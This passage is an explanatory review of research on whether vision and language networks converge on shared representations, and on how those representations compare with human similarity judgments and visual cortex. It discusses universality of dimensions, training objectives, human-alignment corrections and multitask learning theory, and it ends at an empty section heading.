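They fed every model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. From the similarities between photographs, they computed 50 dimensions per model. Each dimension gives every photograph a non-negative number, called a loading. One dimension might have high loadings for animals, another for anything red. They chose the loadings so that photographs with high loadings on the same dimensions are those the model represents as similar.

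To score a dimension, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions of its model one to one with the 50 of every other model, choosing the matching with the best total agreement. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average agreement with its partners:

$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} \cos^2\big(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $w_{m,k}$ is the list of loadings and $\pi(k)$ is the partner in model $m'$. If one model's dimension gives a beagle, a terrier and a lorry the loadings 1, 1 and 0, and another's gives them 1, 0.5 and 0, the agreement is 0.9. With loadings of 1, 0 and 1 it would be 0.25. Even unrelated lists overlap somewhat when no number is negative, so the researchers corrected the scores using shuffled photographs.

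Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached about 64% of the achievable level. Most models had some dimensions that many other models shared and some that were largely their own.

The dimensions that models share mostly correspond to what people would call concepts, such as food or animals, while those peculiar to one model mostly make no sense to people. Online raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared a kind of object or an idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a common object or idea, with or without a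 common appearance.

However, removing a peculiar dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one did, so the peculiar dimensions are not just noise. A large part of each model's way of sorting pictures is therefore neither shared nor interpretable, at least by this method. The method also can't recover features that a network stores on top of one another in the same neurons.

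### Links to people and monkeys

Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the neurons' activity (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and which of three pictures people pick as the odd one out (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions also did better, but its accuracy on human choices was modest, at 42%, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

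The researchers also examined nine models that had received extra training to match human similarity judgments. Eight of the nine had become more universal, even though the extra training rewarded agreement with people, not with other models.

Mahner and colleagues take these results as a sign that universal dimensions reflect the visual world, which shapes both brains and models. The results also fit an explanation based on human choices. People design vision models for tasks they find useful, and the test photographs show everyday objects sorted into human categories. 64 of the models had also learned the same thousand ImageNet labels, so many of them could share a dimension simply because it matches those labels. Leaving out whole families of models changed the ranking little (a correlation of 0.83), which weakens this last concern. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge the human bias in the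 choice of models and pictures.

### Whether the objective affects universality

The study concludes that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, explains universality. Its comparisons each varied one factor while keeping the others roughly the same:

| What varied | Models | Estimated effect | Corrected $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual task | 23 | $\omega^2 = 0.60$ | < 0.001 |
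| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | $g = 1.76$ | 0.065 |
| Training on images, on captions or on both | 9 | $\omega^2 = 0.38$ | 0.43 |
| Architecture | 64 | $\omega^2 = 0.07$ | 0.33 |
| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | 12 | $g = -0.18$ | > 0.99 |

Here $\omega^2$ estimates the share of the variation between models that the factor accounts for, and $g$ is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

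The task had a very large effect. The first comparison used networks from Taskonomy, a project that trained 25 copies of ResNet-50 on the same pictures, each for a different task. It left out two networks that were each the only one of their type. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those that estimated three-dimensional properties, those with geometric tasks and those with two-dimensional tasks. Because the data and architecture were identical, this is the study's cleanest evidence about objectives, and it contradicts any strong claim that they don't matter.

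All the Taskonomy networks scored low, however, with group averages from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Even the classifiers scored low, although their task resembles that of ordinary ImageNet models, so the training pictures probably account for part of the gap. Scores also varied among four other networks that differed only in their training pictures. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored a little over 0.10. But seven CLIP models trained on different web-scale datasets had unusually similar scores, so the choice of data seems to matter much less once the data are broad.

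The other two comparisons of objectives leave open whether the objective matters. A difference of 1.76 standard deviations is very large, and 38% of the variation is a lot, but with only nine or ten models even large effects can fail to reach significance. The study also applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Judging by the reported statistics, it multiplied each $p$ by five, so the difference between contrastive and other self-supervised training had a $p$ of about 0.013 before correction.

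These comparisons also measure only whether one objective produces more universal dimensions than another, not which dimensions are universal. Two groups of models could have the same average universality but share different dimensions with other models. For example, one group might share dimensions for animals and the other dimensions for vehicles. Equal scores would then hide the differences that matter in a dispute about concepts.

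The study supports two limited conclusions. Broad vision models share a good number of human-like object concepts, and this does not require a particular architecture or objective. However, a network trained on a narrow task can learn few of these concepts.

### Learning by reconstruction

Training a network to restore missing pixels encourages it to keep details that matched-view training discards, such as the exact shade of a dog's ear. It is harder to say whether this gives generative models different concepts, because the large comparisons barely examine them as a separate group. Ciernik and colleagues put models that reconstruct images and models that match views in the same self-supervised group. The 162 models include no masked autoencoders and no diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

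The networks in that collection most similar to a diffusion model are three from Taskonomy. One was trained to compress and reconstruct an image, another to fill in a missing region, and a third to remove noise. The dimensions of the noise-removal network were the least universal of any Taskonomy network. That would make sense if it could clean up each patch from the surrounding pixels without recognizing anything. The result may not extend to diffusion models, because turning almost pure noise into a convincing picture of a dog presumably requires knowing what dogs look like.

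Masked autoencoders are also less different from view-matching models than they seem. The hidden and visible parts of a picture are in effect two views of it, and Balestriero and LeCun cite an analysis in which masked autoencoders implicitly match the two. They describe next-word prediction in a similar way. With $\lambda(x)$ for the vector of the context and $\gamma(y)$ for the vector of the next token, as before, the loss is

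$$-\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y) + \log \sum_{v} \exp\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(v)\big)$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens. The first term pulls a context towards its continuation, and the second stops the network from giving every continuation a high score. The two views in this case are the beginning of a text and what follows. They have the subject in common, but also the author's style, which no photograph shows. Balestriero and LeCun therefore expected next-word predictors to spend part of their representation on style and to match vision models less well. Their theorems don't strictly cover next-word prediction, so they treated this as a prediction to test.

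### When matched views determine a representation

The theorem behind this prediction is the one about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) described earlier. It assumes a world with finitely many states $z$, and every picture or caption identifies its state. Training draws pairs of states $(z, z')$ and lowers

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z) - h(z')\rVert^2$$

where $h(z)$ is the vector of $k$ numbers that the network gives to the picture or caption of $z$. To prevent the network from giving everything the same vector, each of the $k$ numbers must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the rest.

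As explained earlier, an image network and a text network reach the same solution if their training pairs link the same states and the best solution is unique up to a rotation. Whether it is unique depends on the matrix

$$K_{zz'} = \frac{\pi(z, z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}}$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of a state and $\pi(z,z')$ is how often training pairs $z$ with $z'$. After setting aside one eigenvalue that is always 1, the solution is unique if the $k$th largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next.

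For example, suppose the world has three equally likely states: a beach in the morning, the same beach in the evening, and a street. The network gives each state a single number. Training always pairs the street with itself, and pairs each beach scene with itself half the time and with the other beach scene half the time. The only solution, apart from swapping the signs, is 0.71 for both beach scenes and −1.41 for the street. Giving the beach scenes 1.22 and −1.22 and the street 0 would also meet the side conditions, but the loss would be 2 instead of 0.

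Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that if the two views always show exactly the same state, no pair connects different states. All the eigenvalues of $K$ are then 1, and every network that meets the side conditions has a loss of 0. In the example, both solutions become equally good. One network could treat the two beach scenes as the same, while another could treat them as opposites with the street halfway between. The networks would disagree about which scenes are similar, even though both had trained on perfect pairs.

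Balestriero and LeCun often describe good views as two observations of one scene. In that case, the theorem has no content unless $k$ is as large as the side conditions allow. Their formal statement also holds when pairs connect different but related states as well. The choice of which states to connect then determines which similarities the networks learn. In the example, someone could have paired the evening beach with an evening street instead.

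A real caption such as "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, so different photographs can have the same caption, which connects their scenes. Li proves that incomplete descriptions like these can make the solution definite again. But the solution then depends on what the descriptions leave out, and captions and photographs leave out different things. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

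Another of their theorems holds even when the solution isn't unique. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of a representation that the scene explains, rather than things like word choice. After the best rotation, the average squared distance between a text representation and an image representation is at least $2k(1-\rho)$, compared with $2k$ for unrelated representations. Li notes that a low $\rho$ therefore rules out a close match, but a high $\rho$ doesn't guarantee one.

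### The same captions and three objectives

To test the prediction, Balestriero and LeCun trained one text network design from scratch on the captions of 29,000 photographs, five captions each. One version learned to match different captions of the same photograph, another to match fragments of a single caption, and a third to predict the next word. None of them saw a picture. The researchers then took 1,000 test photographs and measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours between each text network and two vision models, a small one trained on the same photographs and DINOv2, a widely used model that learned by matching crops:

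| Training of the text network | Overlap with the small vision model | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching different captions | 0.062 | 0.232 |
| Matching fragments of one caption | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Predicting the next word | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| Predicting the next word in pairs of captions | 0.043 | 0.132 |

Chance is 0.010. The network that matched different captions had extra information about which captions belong to the same photograph. In the last comparison, the next-word predictor also received this information, because it read two captions of one photograph in a row, but it gained very little. The objective therefore made most of the difference, rather than the content of the data. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned the training settings only for caption matching.

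They could also measure $\rho$, because every photograph had five captions. In the 32 strongest dimensions, the scene explained 80% of the representation in the network that matched different captions, 66% in the one that matched fragments and 61% in the one that predicted the next word. The best network was still far from DINOv2. Its squared distance after the best rotation was 33.5, compared with 64 for unrelated representations.

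A video experiment also varied the training data for the vision network. One pair of small vision and language networks learned from different frames and different captions of the same clip, and another pair learned from crops of one frame and fragments of one caption. The overlap between vision and language was 0.067 in the first pair and 0.039 in the second. But DINOv2, which also learned from crops, agreed more with the vision network trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132).

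*To Align or Not To Align* (Gupta et al., 2026) starts from the similar idea that objectives define which inputs count as related, so models with different objectives may preserve different notions of similarity. The paper uses this idea to predict which pairs of models researchers can align.

The hospital could apply matched-view training to two accounts of each operation, one by the surgeon and one by a nurse. This training would favor keeping whatever both accounts usually mention and dropping the rest. If only the nurses recorded whether a patient was sedated before signing, the network could lose that fact, although a next-word predictor trained on the nurses' notes would need it to predict them well.

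### Forty-two times fewer samples

At a larger scale, Balestriero and LeCun trained networks on texts that accompany up to 940 million web images and tested them on the Wikipedia pictures and captions from the original work on the Platonic hypothesis. A text network with 109 million weights, trained to match texts about the same image, reached an overlap of 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. The same network trained to predict the next word reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many.

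The ratio is less solid than it sounds. Each sample for the matching network contains three texts, so measured in words the ratio is about 14. The researchers also didn't score the next-word predictor at any earlier point, and it may have reached 0.109 well before the end. Li adds that the two runs differ in how often they repeat data. Comparisons at equal numbers of samples are more convincing. After 21.6 million samples, a smaller network scored 0.108 with matching and 0.071 with next-word prediction. After 900 million, the larger one scored 0.184 and 0.111. (A further matching run with a different setting reached only 0.121.)

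A more serious concern is that the texts already contained information about how pictures look. Each web image came with its original description and two captions, which were written by a program that processed the image with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. When the captions were replaced with a paraphrase of the original description, written by a language model without access to the image, the overlap from matching fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Matching fragments of the original description alone gave 0.055.

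When the texts were only the program's two captions, matching one with the other gave 0.096, and matching fragments of a single caption gave 0.092. Matching different texts had a big advantage over matching fragments, 0.125 against 0.063, only when the texts included both the original descriptions and the program's captions. This is probably because it taught the network to ignore details in an original description, such as a brand name, that a literal account of the picture would leave out. Another test counted how often a network's vectors picked out the right caption for a photograph after one rotation, and there matching the two captions kept a clear lead (38.6% against 32.5%). So matched views help, but how much depends heavily on the texts and the test.

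The network trained on matched texts resembled the vision model more closely than much larger language models did, whether the vision model was DINOv2, CLIP or a masked autoencoder. This is some evidence that vision models trained by reconstruction and by matching share part of their structure.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that matched vision models better were also better at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. The 109-million-weight network weakens this link, because it matches vision models even better but only turns text into vectors and can't solve mathematics problems. So a close match with vision isn't a general sign of a more capable model.

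A large next-word predictor can sometimes do as well as the matching network. In one experiment, the researchers used a method that aligns image vectors with caption vectors without knowing which belong together. They scored it by the average share of candidates that ended up closer than the true partner, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The matching network scored 0.018, and the next-word predictor trained on the same texts scored 0.287. Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model with 8 billion weights, also scored 0.018. But it did worse than the matching network when the researchers used the same alignment to classify photographs into 100 kinds of object. The correct class was among its top five answers for 47.6% of photographs, compared with 64.4% for the matching network.

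## Whether models that agree with each other also agree with people

Two networks that both sort animals by the colour of the background will have similar representations, but neither will sort animals as people do. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people. Two models' similarities between pictures can correlate at 0.9 with each other and at zero with people's. Close agreement with people, however, does guarantee some agreement between models. If each model's similarities correlate at 0.9 with people's, the two models' similarities must correlate at $2 \times 0.9^2 - 1 = 0.62$ or higher with each other.

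### Shared mistakes

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, found that models share errors that people don't make. They tested 24 supervised networks and eight contrastive ones on altered photographs, such as noisy pictures or outlines, that people had also classified. Observers who use a similar strategy should fail on the same pictures, so the researchers compared errors using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. People had an average kappa of 0.32 with each other. If two observers are each right 90% of the time, a kappa of 0.32 means they are both right or both wrong on about 88% of pictures, compared with 82% by chance. The networks were much less consistent with people than with one another, and a supervised and a contrastive network shared errors about as often as two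 networks of the same kind.

The networks' mistakes also differed from people's. As the noise increased, people's errors stayed spread over many categories, while networks came to give almost every image the same label ("knife" for a standard supervised network, "clock" for three contrastive ones). When a picture combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, most networks of both kinds tended to classify it by the skin, whereas people used the outline.

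All of these networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, which may explain their shared habits. Some later models behave more like people. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues note in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) that diffusion models used as classifiers make fairly human-like errors and rely little on texture.

Agreement among models is still some evidence that they agree with people, particularly when the models are very different. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) broke networks with different architectures, tasks and training data into dimensions, much as the 162-model study did, and compared those dimensions with brain scans. The dimensions that the networks shared were also the most brain-like. Fewer than ten of these per network preserved nearly all of its measured similarity to the brain. So few dimensions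 may be enough to separate animals from furniture, but people make many finer distinctions.

### Picking the odd one out

A more direct comparison uses the task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. The pictures come from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object with ordinary English names. To find a network's choice, researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors,

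$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

and take the most similar pair. The remaining picture is the network's odd one out.

In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most people choose the starfish as the odd one out among a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on features like background colour and texture. Suppose a network represents each picture with only two numbers, one for how much the animal looks like a mammal and one for how sandy the colours are. If the fox is $(1, 2)$, the starfish $(0, 1)$ and the cat $(1, 0)$, the cosine similarity is 0.89 between the fox and the starfish, 0.45 between the fox and the cat, and 0 between the starfish and the cat. The network therefore chooses the cat. It represents the distinction that people use, but too weakly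 to affect its choice.

Guessing gives an accuracy of 33%. The best any model can do is about 67%, because people disagree and only about 67% of their answers match the most common answer to the same question. Nearly everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra.

### Objective and data matter more than size

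Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, gave this test to a large collection of vision models. A model's accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10), and neither did its number of weights. Networks with different architectures scored about the same if they had the same objective. But scores varied substantially among Kornblith and colleagues' networks, which differed only in their loss. Contrastive networks were worse at classifying ImageNet than networks that learned only to match two views of a picture, without pushing different pictures apart, but they agreed with people more.

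Training data mattered too. Models that learned from captions or from very large labelled collections generally did best, but more data of the same sort seemed to add little. The image-text models were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet all scored between 60% and 61.5% after a linear correction (described below).

How well models agree with people varies widely between concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the questions by what made people see the closest pair as similar, using 45 dimensions that they had derived from human choices. Models did well when the link was food or animals, and badly when it was sport or royalty. A crown and a throne look different, and only a human institution connects them. Models could also do badly on concepts such as consent, which depend on human institutions too. But sport and royalty also affect people's choices less overall,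 and models generally captured the less important dimensions worse, so the dependence on institutions may not be the cause. Image-text models did much better on sport than most other models.

### Why studies disagree about the objective

In some comparisons, the objective matters much less. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 models and found that models with very different objectives matched brain activity about equally well. *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell, 2021) found clear effects of the task, but also found that reweighting a network's features greatly improved its match with the brain.

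Differences in how networks weight features probably explain part of the disagreement. If researchers can rescale the two numbers in the fox example before comparing them, a network that gives more weight to sandy colours can score as well as one that gives more weight to mammals. In the 2022 odd-one-out study, a linear correction similarly reduced the differences in score between networks trained with different losses. The usual objectives may therefore affect how strongly a network represents a distinction more than whether it represents it at all.

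The level of detail matters as well. Takahashi and colleagues compared 27 models with human odd-one-out judgments. Under RSA, supervised and contrastive networks both had correlations of about 0.4 with people, and CLIP models about 0.5. The researchers then used a method that has to work out for itself which object in the model corresponds to which object in the human data. It looks for the assignment $\Gamma$ that minimizes

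$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 \, \Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is how dissimilar objects $i$ and $j$ are to people, $D'_{kl}$ is how dissimilar objects $k$ and $l$ are in the model, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how much of human object $i$ the method assigns to the model's object $k$. If beagles have the same pattern of distances to everything else in both, the method can pair them without any labels.

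The best CLIP models matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly and some supervised networks about 10%, while self-supervised networks did no better than chance. Yet the contrastive self-supervised networks formed broad clusters that fit human categories about as well as the supervised networks' clusters did. So the training objective mattered much more for matching individual objects than for forming broad categories. This result is somewhat fragile, because several CLIP models also stayed at chance in the solution that best fit the distances. The CLIP models had also learned from different pictures, so the objective may not explain the whole difference. Takahashi and colleagues credit language for the finer match, plausibly, because labels and captions both give a network direct information about how people sort things.

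Generative training on images seems to produce the least human-like similarities. In the same study, a masked autoencoder had an RSA correlation with people of about 0.1. Linhardt and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. None agreed with people on the odd one out more than 45.5% of the time. Self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet alone do roughly as well, although Stable Diffusion learned from a far larger collection. A linear correction improved its agreement with people, but image-text models still agreed more. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity may be a poor way to compare these representations. Still, diffusion models make human-like errors as classifiers, so human-like answers on one task don't guarantee human-like similarities.

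### The same choice for different reasons

A network can also pick the same odd one out as people for a different reason. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues derived 68 dimensions from people's choices and 70 from the choices of VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet labels. Raters who didn't know where each dimension came from judged that the human ones mostly concerned meaning, while the network's more often concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or a mixture of meaning and appearance.

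Some dimensions looked the same in people and the network but weren't. One seemed to stand for animals, but the network gave certain animals very low values and cages and mesh high ones, perhaps because cages often appear in photographs of animals. In a sizable share of questions, people and the network made the same choice based on very different dimensions. CLIP also preferred appearance, but less strongly.

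### Correcting a model with human judgments

In the fox example, dividing the second number by four corrects the network's choice. The vectors become $(1, 0.5)$, $(0, 0.25)$ and $(1, 0)$. The fox now has a similarity of 0.89 with the cat and 0.45 with the starfish, so the starfish is the odd one out.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, did this on a large scale. They replaced each vector $x$ with $Wx + b$ and chose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, where the probability that $i$ and $j$ form the closest pair is

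$$\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

with $S$ here standing for the inner products of the corrected vectors. For one CLIP model, agreement with people on new objects rose from 46.7% to 60.1%. The same correction also worked for a different task, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. There the correlation with people rose from 0.36 to 0.73.

With the simplest version of the correction, only 12% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour, and the model became much worse at learning new categories from five examples. The researchers then added a penalty for changing which pictures lie close together. With the penalty, 76% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour, agreement with people was almost as high as with the simple correction, and the model learned from a few examples slightly better than the original model did.

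A linear correction can stretch, shrink and mix what the vectors contain, but it can't add a distinction they lack. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore think image-text models already represent the concepts people use to organize objects, but arrange them differently. The training objective may explain why, since a network trained to name a thousand classes must separate tabby cats from raccoons but isn't rewarded for placing tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. The correction was less useful for networks trained only on ImageNet, perhaps because they lack some of the concepts.

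The correction is small only in that it is linear. For this CLIP model, $W$ has $768 \times 768$ entries, or about 590,000, and the researchers fitted them to data from a set of 4.7 million human judgments. $W$ also succeeds on other datasets, so it probably didn't just memorize those judgments, but the other datasets also consist of pictures of familiar things.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, went further and retrained whole models. A few thousand pictures are too few for this, so they first used human judgments to correct one model, then had it answer odd-one-out questions about a much larger set of pictures and trained other models on its answers. On questions about broadly different things, retraining raised these models' agreement with the majority of people from 36–57% to 66–69%. The gains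 were smaller on fine distinctions within a category.

The retraining changed what the models treated as similar. One model had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, but afterwards it placed them closer to other animals. Models with different original objectives also became much more alike, as one would expect if they all moved towards the same human judgments. Two general-purpose Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, so broad training on language had not been enough to remove the difference from human judgments.

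If this carries over to consent, the hospital might not need to teach its system the concept from scratch. It could collect people's judgments about a set of cases and use them to adjust how strongly the system weighs what it already represents. But the system's vectors would have to differ between a signature given under sedation and one given freely, and someone would have to think to include such cases in the set.

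### Gaps between models and the visual cortex

Brain activity is a stricter standard than choices between pictures, and models have improved less on it. In November 2026 the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault collected the evidence in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treating convergence as the default and asking where it fails. Networks account for only about half of the variation in neural activity in high-level visual cortex, and this figure has stayed about the same for ten years. Among networks with an ImageNet accuracy above about 70%, the more accurate ones fit the neurons worse. With more training data, the match with human behaviour keeps improving, but the match with neurons levels off.

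Networks also seem to represent features that the brain doesn't. Researchers usually predict the activity of neurons from a network, but Muzellec and Kar also predicted the network from the neurons and found this harder. Mineault suggests that many of the network's extra features are brittle and don't help with new cases. In support of this, networks trained on deliberately misleading pictures were easier to predict from the brain. Recordings cover only a sample of neurons, though, so some of the extra features might exist in neurons that nobody recorded.

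This is compatible with the small shared core that Chen and Bonner found. Their method gives most weight to directions along which the vectors vary a lot, so a network can share those directions with the brain and still have many others of its own. *Representation Biases* (2026) adds that networks tend to represent easy features more strongly, which can distort comparisons with brains too.

Studies disagree about which stage of visual processing differs most between networks and people. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with brain scans. For everyday objects, the networks fully captured the early stages of visual processing but not the later ones, whatever their architecture or training. *MAME* (2026), which used people's perception of altered images, found good agreement on high-level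 features and poor agreement on low-level ones.

### How much people differ

People don't fully agree with each other either. About a third of odd-one-out answers differ from the most common answer, although some of this is noise, since the same person might answer differently on another day. Agreement depends on the question. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2025 tests, agreement was 62% for broadly different things, 66% for fine distinctions within a category, and 89% when the question was which picture fell outside a category. People therefore seem to agree more about categories than about how the categories relate to each other.

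Brain scans suggest that the overall arrangement of visual representations is fairly similar from person to person. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes learning a separate representation of each person's visual brain activity, then translating between people with only a rotation, without knowing which scans came from the same picture. Basic perception varies more. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) cites evidence that people differ substantially in how they detect motion, contrast and colour, which researchers have linked to differences in the anatomy and function of the cortex.

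This evidence is less useful for judging how much concepts vary between cultures. Languages divide the world differently; Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. But THINGS contains only objects with English names, and its scores pool the answers of all participants. A model that matches those scores matches the average answers of one group of online workers, and people elsewhere might group the same objects differently.

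Training on pooled judgments also favours the majority. When asked about broadly different things, the retrained models gave the most common human answer more often than people agreed with each other. If doctors and patients disagree about when sedation invalidates consent, a system trained on their pooled judgments will tend to learn the view of whichever group supplied more judgments.

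## Whether training on many tasks removes the dependence on any one

If the multitask scaling hypothesis is right, networks trained on enough tasks should learn similar representations even if their tasks differ. Until recently nobody had tested this directly, although researchers had measured how useful features learned for one task are for another.

### Features learned for one task and used for another

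For *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) collected four million photographs of rooms in about 600 buildings. Every photograph came with the correct answers for 26 tasks, such as finding edges, estimating the distance to each point, working out which way each surface faces, and classifying the scene. They trained one network per task, and these are the Taskonomy networks discussed earlier. Each has an encoder, which turns a picture into a representation.

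To test whether features learned for task $s$ could serve task $t$, they froze the encoder $E_s$ and trained a small readout $D$ on its output:

$$D_{s \to t} = \arg\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[L_t\big(D(E_s(I)),\, f_t(I)\big)\big]$$

Here $I$ is a picture, $f_t(I)$ is the correct answer and $L_t$ is the loss for task $t$. The readout had few weights and was trained on at most an eighth as much data as the original networks, so, like a linear probe, it could do well only if the information was easy to extract.

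After about 3,000 such transfers, the tasks fell into intuitive groups, such as those about the flat image, those about three-dimensional shape, and those about what things are. By training some networks fully and deriving the rest from them, Zamir and colleagues could solve ten tasks almost as well with about a third of the labels. But transfer was sometimes lopsided. Features learned for estimating surface orientation were more useful for estimating distance than the reverse, even though orientation can be calculated from distances with simple calculus. So a representation can contain all the information a second task needs without making that information easy to use.

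Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, predicted much of this without training any readouts, by using RSA to compare the networks' representations of 500 pictures. Across 17 tasks, the similarity between two networks correlated with how well transfer worked, at 0.70 on average. For 16 of the tasks, the most similar network was among the five best sources. The networks' early layers were alike whatever the task, and the differences grew with depth.

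Dwivedi and Roig also used the networks as starting points for learning a new task, labeling every pixel in a different set of photographs with the object it belongs to. A network first trained to classify scenes scored 0.653, compared with 0.608 for one that started from random weights. A network first trained to compress and reconstruct pictures scored 0.590, lower than with random weights. Training on a single task therefore prepares a network for related tasks but not for tasks in general.

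### What a set of tasks can reveal

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) analyzes how varied training tasks must be to prepare a network for all the others when the tasks share a hidden representation $h(x)$ with $r$ features. In the simplest case, the answer to task $j$ is a weighted sum of the features, $\alpha_j^{\top}h(x)$. If every training task gives a feature a weight of zero, no amount of data on those tasks can reveal it, because a representation without the feature fits all of them equally well. The training tasks reveal the whole representation only if their weight vectors $\alpha_j$ span all $r$ dimensions.

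The eight objects from earlier can illustrate this. Their features are shape $s$, colour $c$ and weight $w$, each equal to +1 or −1. Suppose one task asks for $s + c$ and another for $s - c$. With one row per task, the task vectors form the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{1}{2}A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

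The smallest eigenvalue of the second matrix, which measures how well the tasks cover the features, is 0 because neither task depends on the weight. Adding a thousand more tasks about shape and colour would leave it at 0, but adding a single task whose answer is $w$ would raise it above 0.

Coverage is also a matter of degree. If one task in three requires $w$ and the rest require $s + c$ or $s - c$, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.33. If only one task in a hundred requires $w$, it is 0.01. The bound that Tripuraneni and colleagues prove for a new task divides the error from an imperfect representation by this eigenvalue, so the guarantee weakens as the tasks that need a feature become rarer.

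The same objects show how networks with no tasks in common could converge. Suppose each network stores only its answers. A network trained on $s + c$ and another trained on $s - c$ then have a CKA of 0, because $(s + c)(s - c) = s^2 - c^2 = 0$ for every object. If the first network is instead trained on both of these tasks, and the second on $s + 2c$ and $2s - c$, the CKA is 1. For two objects with shapes $s, s'$ and colours $c, c'$, the inner product of their vectors is $2(ss' + cc')$ in the first network and $5(ss' + cc')$ in the second, so all the similarities are the same up to scale. The networks have converged, but neither represents the objects' weight.

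Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a related result for networks that answer several yes-or-no questions at once from noisy observations. Suppose the hidden state of the world is a list of $D$ numbers, and question $i$ asks on which side of a boundary $c_i^{\top}x = b_i$ the state lies. If $\mu$ is the best estimate of the state after $t$ observations with noise $\sigma$, the correct probability of a yes is

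$$\hat{Y}_i = \Phi\left(\frac{c_i^{\top}\mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $c_i$ has length 1 and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 84% means that the estimate is one standard error beyond the boundary, and 97.7% means two. Each answer thus gives a distance, and enough distances determine the position. With two hidden numbers, any two boundaries that aren't parallel are enough. Without noise, every answer would be simply yes or no, which says nothing about distance.

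A network that gives these probabilities must therefore encode $\mu$, provided that the boundaries span all $D$ dimensions. Experiments tested this with recurrent networks and with GPT-2, an early language model design. Linear readouts recovered the hidden numbers poorly when there were fewer tasks than numbers. Once there were at least as many tasks, readouts from GPT-2 recovered them almost perfectly. The theorem applies to any system that is good enough at the tasks, however it was trained, so Vafidis and colleagues suggest that the variety of tasks is the key factor behind convergence between networks.

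Training on several tasks together can also be more efficient. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) proves that, for a linear model with more tasks than shared features, learning the tasks jointly gives a strictly lower error than learning each one separately.

### Seven tasks on one map

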